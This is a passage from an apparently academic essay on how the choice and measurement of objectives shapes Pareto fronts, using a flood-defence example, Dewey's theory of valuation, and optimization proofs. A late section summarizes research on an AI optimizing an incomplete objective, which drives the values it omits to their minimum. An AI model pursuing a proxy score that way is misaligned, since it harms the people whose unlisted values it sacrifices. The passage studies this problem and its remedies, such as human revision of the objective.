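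Even if the council was the right body to make the decision, it may have solved the wrong problem. Majone and Quade cite a study of weapon systems that set an arbitrary limit on acceptable casualties. Meeting the limit cost 100 million dollars per life saved at the margin, when the same money could probably have saved many more lives elsewhere. The economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, who first reported the case, warned that arbitrary constraints can lead to solutions that even the person who set them would reject.

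Suppose the flood analyst adds habitat to the list of objectives without asking anyone, the council builds the wetland, and the residents turn out to love it. The analyst was right about what the town values. But the council never decided that habitat should count, and it might reasonably object to learning afterwards that the analyst had added it.

People who worry about framing have two complaints, one about error and one about legitimacy, and these call for different remedies. Better analysis can reduce error, and Majone and Quade mostly argue for this remedy. They warn that an analyst may absorb an employer's goals, as when a naval analyst considers only scenarios that suit the weapons the navy wants. They also quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who says that agencies evaluating their own social programmes tend to pick the time frame most likely to show an effect, while sceptics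 pick a short one in which an effect has less chance to appear. Majone and Quade's collection recommends competing studies, so that readers can compare work with different biases.

Even a good analysis does not give the analyst authority to choose the town's objectives. The science-policy researcher Andy Stirling treats this as a question of power. In *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"*, Stirling (2008) distinguishes appraisal, which informs a choice about a technology, from commitment, the choice itself. An appraisal closes down the debate when it ends in one recommendation that makes a commitment look justified, and opens it up when it shows how the answer changes with the framing. In the flood example, publishing only the front for cost and euros of damage would close down the debate, while also publishing the front for households would open it up.

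Involving the public does not automatically solve the problem. In an earlier chapter, *Opening up or closing down?*, Stirling argues that public participation and expert analysis can each open up or close down the range of options. Residents on a citizens' panel may be able to vote on minor repairs, the wall and the reservoir, but have no way to put the wetland back on the list.

Levidow (2022) describes something similar in public assessments of agricultural biotechnology. The organizers imposed boundaries between biotechnology and its alternatives, between scientific and policy issues, and between expert and lay roles. Discussion tended to start from a supposedly common problem, how to make the technology safe or acceptable, and some participants challenged this. The exercises made governments somewhat accountable for how they regulated the technology, but not for which innovations they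 chose to pursue.

Stirling thinks the two complaints usually have the same remedy. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) presents public engagement as a way to be more rigorous as well as more democratic. This is plausible when the public knows something the analyst doesn't, such as which streets flood first. Consulting more people makes a bad list of objectives less likely, but a council with full authority can still vote for one after wide consultation.

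### Selection and agreement

Critics of the framing view can reply that every inquiry selects what to study. Weber made this point about social science in 1904, and he did not think selection made the findings less sound. Majone and Quade quote the systems theorist Peter Checkland on how hard selection is to avoid. A transport problem becomes a land-use problem, then a conservation problem, then a political one, so the analyst has to draw a boundary somewhere. If drawing that boundary counts as deciding, then every researcher is deciding, and the charge against the analyst is trivial.

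This objection defeats the claim that all framing is deciding, but not the narrower claim that some framing is. Reporting costs in pounds instead of euros leaves every comparison between plans the same, but counting only the town's own residents may change which plans are eliminated, and people in the village downstream would have good reason to object. In this narrower sense, framing makes part of the decision when a selection removes an option and someone with a stake in the decision could reasonably reject that selection. Anyone who claims this has happened should have to show that both conditions hold in the case at hand.

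Another objection is that sensible people would agree on the list in most cases. Nearly everyone wants a flood scheme to save lives, prevent damage and cost little, and governments publish standard guidance on measuring these things. If any competent person would draw up the same list, it hardly matters who does.

Real agreement is a good answer to the complaint about legitimacy, but a weaker answer to the complaint about error, since a whole profession can agree on a poor measure. Often people agree only on the words. Everyone on CarCorp's business team accepted that a good lead brings the dealer business, and hardly anyone is against clean rivers, but people disagree about how to measure these things. It also matters who agrees. Sanitary engineers had long agreed about oxygen, but the agency could not learn from their agreement what people along the Delaware wanted from their river. In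 another example, from Majone and Quade, health planners who assume that medical need is an objective quantity try to meet a fixed amount of it instead of asking how to divide scarce resources among competing programmes.

None of these works estimates how often people in real decisions agree on the measures as well as the objectives. Majone and Quade were collecting mistakes, so their cases can't show what is typical. But there is a fairly easy test for a single decision. A second analyst, preferably one who works for somebody with different interests, lists objectives and measures without seeing the first list, then recomputes the front. If the same plans appear on both fronts, the objection was right about that decision.

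## The view that objectives are worked out during the analysis

When two analysts draw up different lists of objectives for the same town, there may not yet be an answer, on the constructive view, to which list matches what the town wants. The residents know that they don't want their kitchens to flood, but most have never had to consider whether they would give up their view of the river to prevent it. They may not form an opinion until they see a drawing of a flood wall.

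People who hold this view agree with the framing view that nothing outside the analysis fixes the whole list of objectives. But besides checking who wrote the list, they want the council to be able to rewrite it after learning what each plan would involve.

### Dewey on ends and their costs

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) set out the philosophical basis for this view in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) and other works. He distinguished prizing something, which means liking it and tending to go after it, from appraising it, which means asking whether it is worth going after. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, a walker on the way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log long enough to cross, but it is narrow at one end and she has bad balance, so she could fall and injure herself. The lake now seems less attractive,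 and she may give up on it. Looking for a means to her end has led her to reappraise the end. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as fixed before investigating what reaching it would take and what would follow.

Hume could easily explain this case. The walker wanted both to see the lake and to avoid injury, and a fact about the log brought those wants into conflict. Dewey accepted part of this objection. He agreed that deliberation has to start somewhere, and wrote that judgment eventually runs up against "the brute act of holding something dear". But he thought people could appraise that attachment later, perhaps because of what happened when they acted on it.

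Another example, a man buying a suit, is harder to explain as a conflict between fixed wants. The man usually cares more about price and durability than about style, and if those priorities were enough to decide, he could rank the suits as soon as he saw them. But he needs this suit for interviews for a much better-paid job. He may decide that style matters most because he has to make a good impression, or that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit only until he is hired. Dewey concluded that people can't tell how much weight a quality deserves until they see how it combines with other qualities in the options they have.

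A follower of Hume can reply that the man wanted a better job all along and has only worked out which suit would help him get it. That explains why his weights changed in the shop. But Dewey thought the man could then come to care more about style, and not only for its effect on employers, which the reply explains less well.

A Pareto front already gives decision makers some of what Dewey wanted. When a council sees that the reservoir costs 40 million euros more than the wall, it may find that it cares less than it had thought about preventing the last 2 million euros a year of damage. But if the wall would cut the old town off from the river, and nobody listed access to the river as an objective, the front won't show this and the council has to learn it some other way.

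### From a vague end to a definite one

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what leads to their ends, not about the ends themselves. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai titled a 1962 paper with the opposite claim, "Deliberation Is of Ends". *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Kolnai the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out whether a log will bear a walker's weight is theoretical reasoning because it answers a question of fact, even if she then acts on the answer.

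The constructive view depends only on there being some reasoning about ends, which is a weaker claim than Kolnai's. Vague ends seem to call for such reasoning. People want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*) without being clear about what either would require of them. Until they are clearer, they can't begin to look for means. Philosophers call making a vague end definite "specification".

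Suppose a 64-year-old teacher wants a good retirement. She could move to the coast, stay near her daughter, or keep teaching two days a week, but she can't compare these plans until she knows what would make a retirement good. She remembers that school holidays always made her restless after a fortnight. She thinks about which retired colleagues she envied and which she didn't. She concludes that, for her, a good retirement is one in which other people still rely on her.

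Having people rely on her is part of what the good retirement consists of, rather than a means to it. A bigger pension would be a means, because it would help bring about a good retirement later. Wiggins (1980) draws this distinction in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle first published in 1975. A cloak is a means to keeping warm and a drug is a means to relieving pain, because each helps cause a result that was specific and settled beforehand. A constituent of an end counts in itself as achieving the end, wholly or in part.

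She hasn't picked a new end at random either. It has to explain why she was restless on her holidays and fit with her other commitments, such as a promise to help with her grandchildren. If she had decided to spend her seventies counting lorries, her friends could fairly have asked what that had to do with a good retirement. She can also be wrong about what she wants. If she joins three charities and ends up exhausted and resentful, she may conclude that she was mistaken, even if she got everything she asked for.

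Wiggins reads Aristotle as thinking that specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem. Henry Richardson argues in *Practical reasoning about final ends* (1994) that people can determine their ends rationally. His earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, defended choosing a specification by how well it fits a person's other ends.

Fit rules out some answers but may leave several. The teacher's memories might fit equally well with tutoring and with looking after her grandchildren. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this kind of reflection has no straightforward criteria of success and that it is often unclear when it is complete, so it gives an analyst no rule for when to stop revising a list of objectives. Even so, the teacher seems to have reasoned about her ends, since she had evidence, drew a conclusion from it and could later discover that she had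 made a mistake. The lack of clear criteria encourages many social scientists to assume that nobody can reason about final ends at all, but her case suggests that this assumption is too strong.

The problem is harder when many people share the vague end. Nearly everyone wants a fair tax. Under a flat tax of 10 percent, a person earning 20,000 euros pays 2,000 and one earning 200,000 pays 20,000. One citizen calls this fair because both give up the same share of their income, while another calls it unfair because the first person gives up groceries and the second gives up a holiday. Each specification may fit perfectly with its holder's other beliefs. In the chapter *Interpersonal deliberation*, Richardson tries to extend his account to groups, since people so often deliberate together. But fit with a person's existing ends can't settle a dispute between people whose ends differ, so the two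 citizens would have to persuade each other or vote.

### The instrumentalist's redescription

An instrumentalist, who agrees with Hume that reasoning can't supply ends, can say that the teacher had a vague end from the start, a good retirement, and has discovered that having people rely on her is the means to it.

This stretches the word "means" to cover what Wiggins calls constituents. To check whether a drug relieves pain, a doctor gives it to patients and asks whether the pain has gone. To check in the same way whether being relied on produces a good retirement, the teacher would already need to know what a good retirement was, which is what she was trying to work out.

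Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) suggests a better version of the redescription. Roughly, a person cares about something if the thought of it would please her when she pictured it fully and vividly, perhaps while sober, awake and undisturbed. The teacher could then find out what she wants by imagining several retirements in detail and noticing which pleases her. She could also get it wrong by imagining them badly. This explains both her reasoning and her possible mistake without supposing that reason supplies ends, and it may be right for a single person.

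It works less well for a council, because thirty councillors may all picture the wetland vividly and each react differently. Imagining it in more detail won't determine whose reaction counts.

Treating the specification of an end as finding a means also weakens the instrumental view of analysis. An analyst who decides alone that "flood harm" means euros of damage would then have supplied only a means, although the instrumental view is supposed to give the council a say in such choices. An instrumentalist who uses "means" this broadly can no longer reassure the council by saying that the analyst supplies only means.

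### Building the problem with the client

Some specialists in decision aiding, a branch of operations research, think that analysts should help clients with specification. The French operations researcher Bernard Roy held that a decision aid helps people build their preferences, rather than recording preferences that were already complete. In 2008, Alexis Tsoukias made a similar point about how problems are formulated. *Rival framings* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2017) summarizes him as saying that analysts who use classical decision theory formulate a problem to suit their modelling approach. For instance, an analyst whose software handles two objectives may formulate the client's problem with two objectives. In the approach he called "constructive", the analyst and the client construct both the formulation and the solution together.

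Quinn and colleagues take their motto from Milan Zeleny, who thought that decision making meant constructing a maze. It "does not mean finding our ways through a fixed maze", he wrote in 1989. In the flood example, the maze includes the constraints and the possible plans as well as the objectives. If the town has no right to build along the riverbank, it could try to buy that right, and the wall would become feasible if it succeeded. If residents object that the wall would block their view, an engineer might propose a lower wall with flood-proof doors on the nearest houses, a plan that nobody had a reason to design before the objection.

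It can be hard to tell whether an interview is building preferences or recording them, because the transcript would look the same either way. When Keeney's questions lead a councillor to say that a wall matters because floods kill people, the instrumental view is that the answer reports a value the councillor already had. On the constructive view, the question may have helped to form that value. If the councillor gives a different answer a month later, an analyst who is recording values has to treat one of the answers as a mistake, but an analyst who is helping to build them can ask what the councillor has learned in the meantime.

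If an analyst helps a client form a preference, the client may sincerely agree with a value that was originally the analyst's. Agreement at the end of the process is therefore weaker evidence that the values are the client's own than it would be after a simple interview, in which the client can notice and correct a preference the analyst wrote down wrongly. One precaution is to work through several formulations of the problem, as Quinn and colleagues did for reservoirs in Vietnam, so that the client can see what each one leaves out.

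### Mapping pathways so that the public can revise its goals

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, apply Dewey's ideas to large environmental assessments, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They reject the arrangement in which politicians set an objective and experts look for the best means to it. The side effects of even the best means may give people a reason to change the objective, and politicians can't consider those effects until someone has studied them.

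Their alternative, the "pragmatic-enlightened model", works as follows:

1. Researchers define the problem together with people it affects. If the definition is disputed, the assessment explores several definitions and the objectives that go with each.
2. Researchers map several policy pathways, each of which combines objectives with means. For each pathway they trace the direct effects, any later effects that strengthen or undo them, and the effects on other things people care about.
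3. The public debates the published pathways and policymakers choose. This step is outside the scientific assessment.
4. Once a policy is in force, researchers study what it actually did, and the next assessment starts from their findings.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch illustrate the second step with a hypothetical case. A government wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, so it taxes carbon and subsidizes renewable energy. At first this appears to work, partly because the world burns a lot of bioenergy, which is fuel made from plants. But growing the plants on a large scale changes how people use land, which can release greenhouse gases and undo some of the benefit. It can also raise food prices. Burning less fossil fuel, however, makes the air cleaner.

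Nobody had listed food security as an objective, because nobody had thought a climate policy would threaten it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say it would now have to go on the list, and that people might have to weigh the existing objectives differently or even revise the 2°C goal itself. A map of this kind lets people compare different lists of objectives, in addition to comparing options on one list as an ordinary Pareto front does.

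Edenhofer and Kowarsch compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The map doesn't determine which pathway to take. They say that finding an acceptable compromise between objectives requires fair democratic procedures and a social welfare function, which is a rule for combining benefits and harms to different people.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch think that the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions already follows their model to some extent. Its 2014 report set out the implications of several levels of ambition instead of recommending one, and an IPCC special report in 2011 compared competing accounts of the future of bioenergy. Edenhofer co-chaired the working group, so he is not an independent judge. He and Kowarsch also identify gaps, such as the shortage of studies of the effects of existing climate policies, and they expect some governments to resist having their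 policies evaluated. Their argument gives good reasons to produce the maps, but they don't report a case in which a public read one and revised its goals, so how often that would happen is still an open question.

### Who chooses the framings?

Researchers can't map every possible pathway, so somebody has to choose a few. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They propose that policymakers and other stakeholders help to choose, and that the pathways reflect several important and disputed political positions. But somebody has to choose the stakeholders and decide which positions are important, and if a committee does that, somebody has to appoint the committee. The hardest objection to the constructive view is that each of these choices requires a value judgment, so the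 view may only have moved the framing problem to an earlier step.

Dewey answered that people don't have to justify all of these choices before they start, because they can revise any that turn out badly. This is a good reply to anyone who demands an ultimate end from which to derive all the others, since no other field of inquiry starts from premises beyond doubt. In practice, though, an early choice can hide the evidence that would have led people to revise it.

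Let O₀ be the council's first list of objectives. The council studies the plans on the front P(S, O₀), learns about their side effects and revises the list to O₁. It then studies the new front P(S, O₁) and repeats the process until the list stops changing. Suppose O₀ contains cost and euros of damage, so the front consists of minor repairs, the wall and the reservoir. The council learns that the reservoir would flood a farm and adds loss of farmland to the list. The wetland would also take some farmland and the wall would take none, so the wall still dominates the wetland. The council studies only the plans on the front, so it never learns that the wetland would bring back the birds and never adds habitat to the list.

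If the council had started with cost and households flooded, the wetland would have been on the first front. The council would have studied it, and might well have added habitat as an objective. So the same council, just as willing to revise its objectives, can settle on different lists depending on where it starts. Waiting to see how the chosen plan works out doesn't solve this, because people don't know the consequences of trials they haven't performed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing Dewey. The town also can't easily take down a wall once it has paid for one. Revising objectives works better if the council also looks briefly at the dominated plans.

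Involving more kinds of people also helps. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that researchers alone can hardly be aware of every relevant objective. Suppose each person the council consults has a one in five chance of thinking of habitat, independently of the others. The chance that n people all miss it is 0.8ⁿ, which is 80 percent for one person and about 11 percent for ten. But if all ten sit on the same finance committee and think alike, the chance may still be close to 80 percent. The variety of people consulted therefore matters more than their number, and whoever invites them controls that variety. In the biotechnology exercises that Levidow described, the organizers invited the public but still set the boundaries of the discussion. Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave open what form participation should take, so their model doesn't yet include a way to prevent this.

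A more modest reply is that the regress can stop with somebody accountable, even though nobody is neutral. An elected council can decide who sits on the flood panel, publish its reasons and face the voters. It can also adopt a general rule for membership before any scheme comes up. Councillors voting for the rule don't yet know whether it will favour a wall or a wetland, so they have less opportunity to use it to get the result they want. The rule still expresses values, as would be obvious if it admitted only property owners.

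Of the three replies, accountability best answers the complaint about legitimacy, but it does little to prevent error, since voters can miss the same things as their council. The instrumental view also needs accountability, because it relies on the authority of a council that is accountable but not neutral, so the regress is no reason to prefer that view. But accountability to voters doesn't protect the residents of the village downstream, who can't vote in the town's elections. They would need a seat on the panel, or a regional authority accountable to both places.

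## What adding or omitting an objective does to the front

Adding people to the panel that chooses the objectives usually makes the list of objectives longer. With one exception, a longer list keeps every option already on the Pareto front and may restore some that the shorter list eliminated. The exception occurs when options tie on every original objective, because a new objective can break the tie and remove the worse ones from the front.

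### The proof and its exception

Let f₁, …, fₖ be the old measures and fₖ₊₁ a new one. Assume no two options tie on all the old measures. Take any option x on the old front, and suppose some option y dominates x when fₖ₊₁ is included.

1. Then y scores at least as well as x on every measure, including all the old ones.
2. If y also scored strictly better on any old measure, y would have dominated x on the old list, and x would not have been on the old front.
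3. So y and x must have identical scores on all the old measures, which the assumption rules out.

Therefore, no option can dominate x on the longer list of objectives, so x stays on the front. An eliminated option joins the front if it does better on the new measure than every option that used to dominate it.

Adding an objective can remove an option from the front only if that option ties with another on every existing objective. Suppose the town could build its wall on either bank of the river, and each version costs 40 million euros and leaves 4 million a year of damage. Neither dominates the other, so both are on the front. If the east wall would displace 120 homes and the west wall 150, adding homes displaced as an objective removes the west wall. At least one option from each tied group always stays on the front, because only another member of the group could dominate it.

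Ties are rare when analysts measure cost to the nearest euro, but not when they use coarse scales. If a panel rates options from 1 to 5 on two criteria, there are only 25 possible pairs of scores, so at least two of any 26 options have the same scores on both.

Some published statements of the result are too strong. Emmerich and Deutz write that new objectives will "always increase the size of the Pareto front". They argue that if neither of two options dominates the other, each must beat the other on something, and a new objective can't change that. They overlook pairs with identical scores. The proof in *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives* (2016) has the same gap.

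Adding an objective can also leave the front unchanged. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) proves that this happens when the new measure depends only on the old ones and never improves when they get worse. If the town adds "damage to insured property" and the analyst estimates it as half of total damage, no plan enters or leaves the front. Fliege (2006), in *The Effects of Adding Objectives to an Optimisation Problem*, studies the effect of new objectives under several definitions of an efficient option. A strictly efficient option, meaning one that no other option equals or beats on every objective, stays strictly efficient whatever objectives are added.

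### The wetland returns

The town now adds the number of homes each plan would displace to its original two objectives.

| Plan | Cost (millions of euros) | Expected damage (millions of euros a year) | Homes displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, minor repairs | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B, a wall | 40 | 4 | 120 |
| C, a reservoir | 80 | 2 | 200 |
| D, a restored wetland | 45 | 5 | 10 |

Only the wall dominated the wetland before, but the wall displaces 110 more homes. The wetland therefore joins the front, which now contains all four plans.

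The wetland can also be the best plan. Suppose again that p, the town's price for avoiding one million a year of damage, is 10, and let q be the number of millions it would pay to avoid displacing one home. The totals are then 100 for minor repairs, 80 + 120q for the wall, 100 + 200q for the reservoir and 95 + 10q for the wetland. The wetland has the lowest total when q is between about 0.136 and 0.5, or roughly 136,000 to 500,000 euros per home. Without the third column, the wetland was not the best plan at any p.

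Remembering the homes later doesn't fully repair the omission. Suppose q is 0.2 and the council sees only the old front, but one councillor mentions the homes before the vote. The wall's total is now 104, so the council switches to minor repairs, which total 100. It doesn't consider the wetland, which would total 97, because the old front leaves it out.

### The best plan in the inferior region

By the same result, if no two options tie on the remaining measures, deleting an objective can remove options from the front but cannot add any. An analyst can therefore keep a plan off the front by omitting an objective, but not by adding one.

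Planners had built least-cost models, and later multi-objective ones, in the hope of computing "the answer". But the models left out important elements of planning. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), Brill argued that the best plan might therefore lie in the "inferior region", the planners' name for the dominated options.

How often this happens depends on what the model omits. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, thought that planners usually leave out at least one objective, since many are hard to quantify. The problem is therefore common in principle, but that doesn't make a typical dominated plan good. Any plan can get onto the front if somebody adds an objective on which it scores best. The wetland deserves a second look because people care about losing their homes.

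In *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Willis and Petraglia (1987) discuss a well-known case with a single objective. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would supply nine nutrients, choosing from 77 foods. He arrived at wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dry navy beans. The model had no objective for taste or variety. Willis and Petraglia point out that if a school or prison serves meals that people won't eat, much of the food is thrown away and the diners don't get the nutrients. A somewhat more expensive diet that people would eat would be better in practice, even though it would be inferior in the model.

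### Hop, skip and jump

Brill wanted planners to use models to generate alternatives for people to examine. The alternatives should do nearly as well as the best plan on the modelled objectives but have very different designs. If many designs score about the same in the model, some may be much better on whatever the model leaves out.

His method, called hop, skip and jump, looks for such designs one at a time. A plan here is a set of quantities, such as the number of houses to build in each zone. Chang and colleagues describe the version for a single cost objective as follows:

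1. Find the cheapest plan that meets the constraints, and call its cost c*.
2. Choose an acceptable extra cost a, and set a target T = c* + a.
3. Look for a second plan that meets the original constraints and costs no more than T. Among such plans, pick the one that makes least use of whatever the first plan used. Formally, minimize the sum of the quantities that were above zero in the first plan.
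4. Repeat, each time minimizing the sum of the quantities that were above zero in any earlier plan.
5. Stop when there are enough different plans or when the search finds no new ones.

With several objectives, the planner can start by optimizing a weighted sum or by optimizing one objective, with or without targets for the others. In later rounds, the planner relaxes the targets by acceptable amounts.

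Suppose a town has to place 100 houses in four zones, each with room for 60. A house costs 200,000 euros to build in the north, 205,000 in the east, 210,000 in the south and 215,000 in the west. The cheapest plan puts 60 houses in the north and 40 in the east, for 20.2 million euros. If the town accepts 5 percent more, a plan can cost up to 21.21 million. The second plan should put as few houses as possible in the north and east. It can avoid both zones, because 60 houses in the south and 40 in the west cost 21.2 million. The next round would again minimize the number of houses in zones already used, but the two plans together use all four zones, so that number is 100 for every plan and the search ends. If the northern zone contains the town's favourite meadow, which nobody put in the model, the residents can now see a plan that spares it for an extra million euros.

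Brill, Chang and Hopkins tried the method on a real planning problem in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982). They represented the problem, which came from a regional planning commission, with a linear model that had several objectives. The method produced plans that performed well on those objectives but used the land in drastically different ways. They compared the plans by eye and with simple numerical measures of difference. The case shows that very different plans can have nearly equal scores, as Brill's argument requires. Whether any of them is better than the original depends on objectives outside the model, which people have to judge.

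The method also requires the planner to decide how much worse a plan may be and still count as nearly as good. Chang and colleagues allowed 5 and 10 percent extra cost when they ran the method on a hypothetical wastewater system. In the flood example, the wetland costs 12.5 percent more than the wall and leaves 25 percent more damage, so a planner who started from the wall and allowed each objective to be up to 10 percent worse would miss the wetland.

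The planner must also define "different", because two housing plans can use entirely different zones and be equally bad for birds. Willis and Petraglia relay a warning that when there are too many plans to present, a modeller who shortens the list by inspection may favour plans that suit the modeller's own preferences. They describe statistical methods that group similar plans, but the groups depend on how the analyst measures similarity.

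Generating alternatives therefore doesn't remove value judgments from the analysis, but it can expose an unnoticed omission, because people may realize they care about a meadow when they compare a plan that builds on it with one that doesn't.

### Including everything

Simply listing everything that anyone might care about would put everybody's preferred option on the front, but also many options that nobody wants. In Emmerich and Deutz's car example, the Lincoln is slower and more expensive than the BMW, but it is the longest car on the list. Adding length as an objective puts the Lincoln on the front, which doesn't help a buyer who doesn't care about length.

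A long list also eliminates very little, and some simple probability shows how quickly the front grows. Suppose there are n options, their scores on different objectives are independent, and no scores tie. Start with two objectives, and line up the options from best to worst on the first. The option in place i is on the front only if its second score is the best among the first i options. Each of those i options is equally likely to have the best second score, so the probability is 1/i. The expected number on the front is therefore

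1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 5.2 for 100 options. Call this sum Hₙ.

For three objectives, line up the options by the first objective again. The option in place i is on the front only if none of the earlier options dominates it on the other two. By the previous calculation, Hᵢ of the first i options are undominated on those two objectives on average, so the option in place i is one of them with probability Hᵢ/i. The expected number on the front is

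H₁/1 + H₂/2 + … + Hₙ/n = ½(Hₙ² + 1 + 1/2² + … + 1/n²).

For 100 options this is about ½(26.91 + 1.63), or 14.3. The same argument works for any number of objectives. If Mₖ(i) is the expected number of undominated options among i options with k objectives, then Mₖ₊₁(n) is the sum of Mₖ(i)/i for i from 1 to n. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) contains an equivalent formula. For 100 options it gives these averages:

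| Number of objectives | Undominated options out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 7 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

With enough objectives, the front eliminates almost no options. One random option beats another on all k objectives with probability 1/2ᵏ, and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of options. The expected number of pairs in which the first option dominates the second is therefore n(n − 1)/2ᵏ, which falls to about 1 when k is near 2 log₂ n. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* that this is the critical rate for large n. If the number of objectives grows faster, the probability that any option is dominated tends to zero. The threshold is about 13 objectives for 100 options and only about 40 for a million.

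Real objectives are rarely independent. The front is smaller when two objectives tend to rise and fall together, as repair bills and the number of flooded homes do, because one option is then more likely to dominate another. It is larger when they conflict. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, counted undominated options in 30 randomly generated problems, each with ten yes-or-no choices, giving 1,024 possible options. Fewer than 5 percent of the options were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 percent with twenty. The problems were artificial, so the exact percentages don't carry over to flood schemes, but growth in the undominated share is hard to avoid unless the objectives largely duplicate each other.

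With only four flood plans, a long list of objectives does little harm, since councillors can read about all four plans. With a thousand computer-generated designs and fifteen objectives, they would need somebody to shortlist designs or set weights, so the framer's influence would move to that later step. This may still be an improvement, since analysts check weights more routinely than they check the list of objectives.

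### Turning an objective into a limit

Analysts often shorten a list of objectives by turning some of them into constraints. The council could compare plans on cost and damage alone and require that no plan displace more than a certain number of homes.

| Maximum homes displaced | Plans allowed | Front on cost and damage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| 150 | A, B, D | A, B |
| 100 | A, D | A, D |
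| 5 | A | A |

A limit of 150 displaced homes removes the reservoir, however much damage it prevents. The wall and the wetland both meet the limit, but the wall still dominates the wetland because the comparison ignores that the wetland displaces 110 fewer homes. A limit of 100 also removes the wall, so the wetland returns to the front. The council never sees all four plans at once, although all four are undominated when displaced homes are an objective.

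Under a constraint of at most 100 displaced homes, displacement doesn't count against a plan until it exceeds the limit, and then no benefit can make up for it. That may be right if residents have a legal right to stay, or if the council thinks that nobody should lose a home to save others money. A limit expresses these values better than a price does. It is a poor fit for a council that would accept 101 displaced homes in return for much better protection.

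Suppose again that no options tie on the remaining objectives. The constraint method can then recover the whole front by running every limit on homes displaced. An option that is undominated under some limit is also undominated on the full list of objectives, because any option that dominated it there would displace no more homes and so would meet the limit too. Every option on the full front also appears under at least one limit, the number of homes that the option itself displaces. In the table, the four fronts together contain all four plans.

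### Optimizing part of what people value

An omission may do more damage when a powerful optimizer works on the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this with a model of a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises continuously with each of them.
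- A state s of the world is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises continuously with each attribute. Once the robot reaches the limit, more of one attribute requires less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's score rises with some of the attributes but ignores the rest, and the robot pushes the score as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the score.

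Suppose a town divides 10 units of resources between flood protection x and habitat y, and values the result at √x + √y. It starts with x = 2 and y = 8, for a value of 4.24. A robot that maximizes only flood protection at first raises the value, which reaches 4.47 when x = y = 5. If the robot continues to x = 10 and y = 0, the value falls to 3.16, lower than at the start.

The loss stops there because habitat can't fall below zero. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing any attribute too far makes the state either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete score eventually drives utility to u or below, however low u is, provided that the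 floor of a missing attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with a few technical conditions, are enough to satisfy the compactness condition.

One example of the effect of omitting objectives is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the system optimizes only the first two, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. Optimizing any other pair also ends in a loss of utility.

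These theorems concern a single score, but the first argument also applies to a front. Suppose the town has a third attribute, access to the river, and the analyst computes a front for protection and access but omits habitat. If an option on that front had any habitat above the floor, the robot could convert a little of it into protection, and the new option would dominate the old one. So every option on the front has habitat at its floor. The result about large losses also applies. If the states worth at least u form a compact set, they have a lowest level of habitat, and if the floor is below it, every option on the front is worth less than u. In this model, showing the council a whole front instead of one optimum does not guard against the effects of an omission.

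The argument doesn't apply to the flood table. On cost and damage alone, minor repairs are on the front, yet they displace no homes, which is the best possible result on the omitted objective. The proof requires options that vary continuously, so that the robot can always trade a little of a missing attribute for a little of a listed one, but the table has only four fixed plans. The proof also fails if the attributes support each other, as when a restored floodplain both holds back water and shelters birds. The theorems therefore apply better to a computer varying thousands of designs than to a council comparing a few.

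A front also has two advantages for the council over a maximized score. If the list of objectives is complete, the front contains the option with the highest utility, whatever weights the person gives them, while a single score can miss that option if its weights are wrong. The front is also only a set of proposals, so the council can still reject all of them, whereas the robot in the model changes the world as it optimizes.

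One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for the robot to keep every unlisted attribute at its present level. If its score also values the listed attributes as the person does, any gain in the score is a real gain. This amounts to adding a constraint for each missing objective, which they concede is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

The other remedy is to let the person revise the score as the robot works. At the start of the town's example, an extra unit of protection is worth about 0.35 and an extra unit of habitat about 0.18, so it makes sense to ask only for protection. At x = y = 5 the two are worth the same, and the town should stop the robot or change its instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions. But it works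 only if the person can tell, at each revision, how much she cares about every attribute, including the ones the robot's score leaves out.

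## What the choice of measure does to the front

An analyst with a complete list of objectives still has to choose how to measure each one. Some of these choices don't affect which plans are on the Pareto front, such as reporting flood damage in pounds instead of euros or squaring every damage figure.

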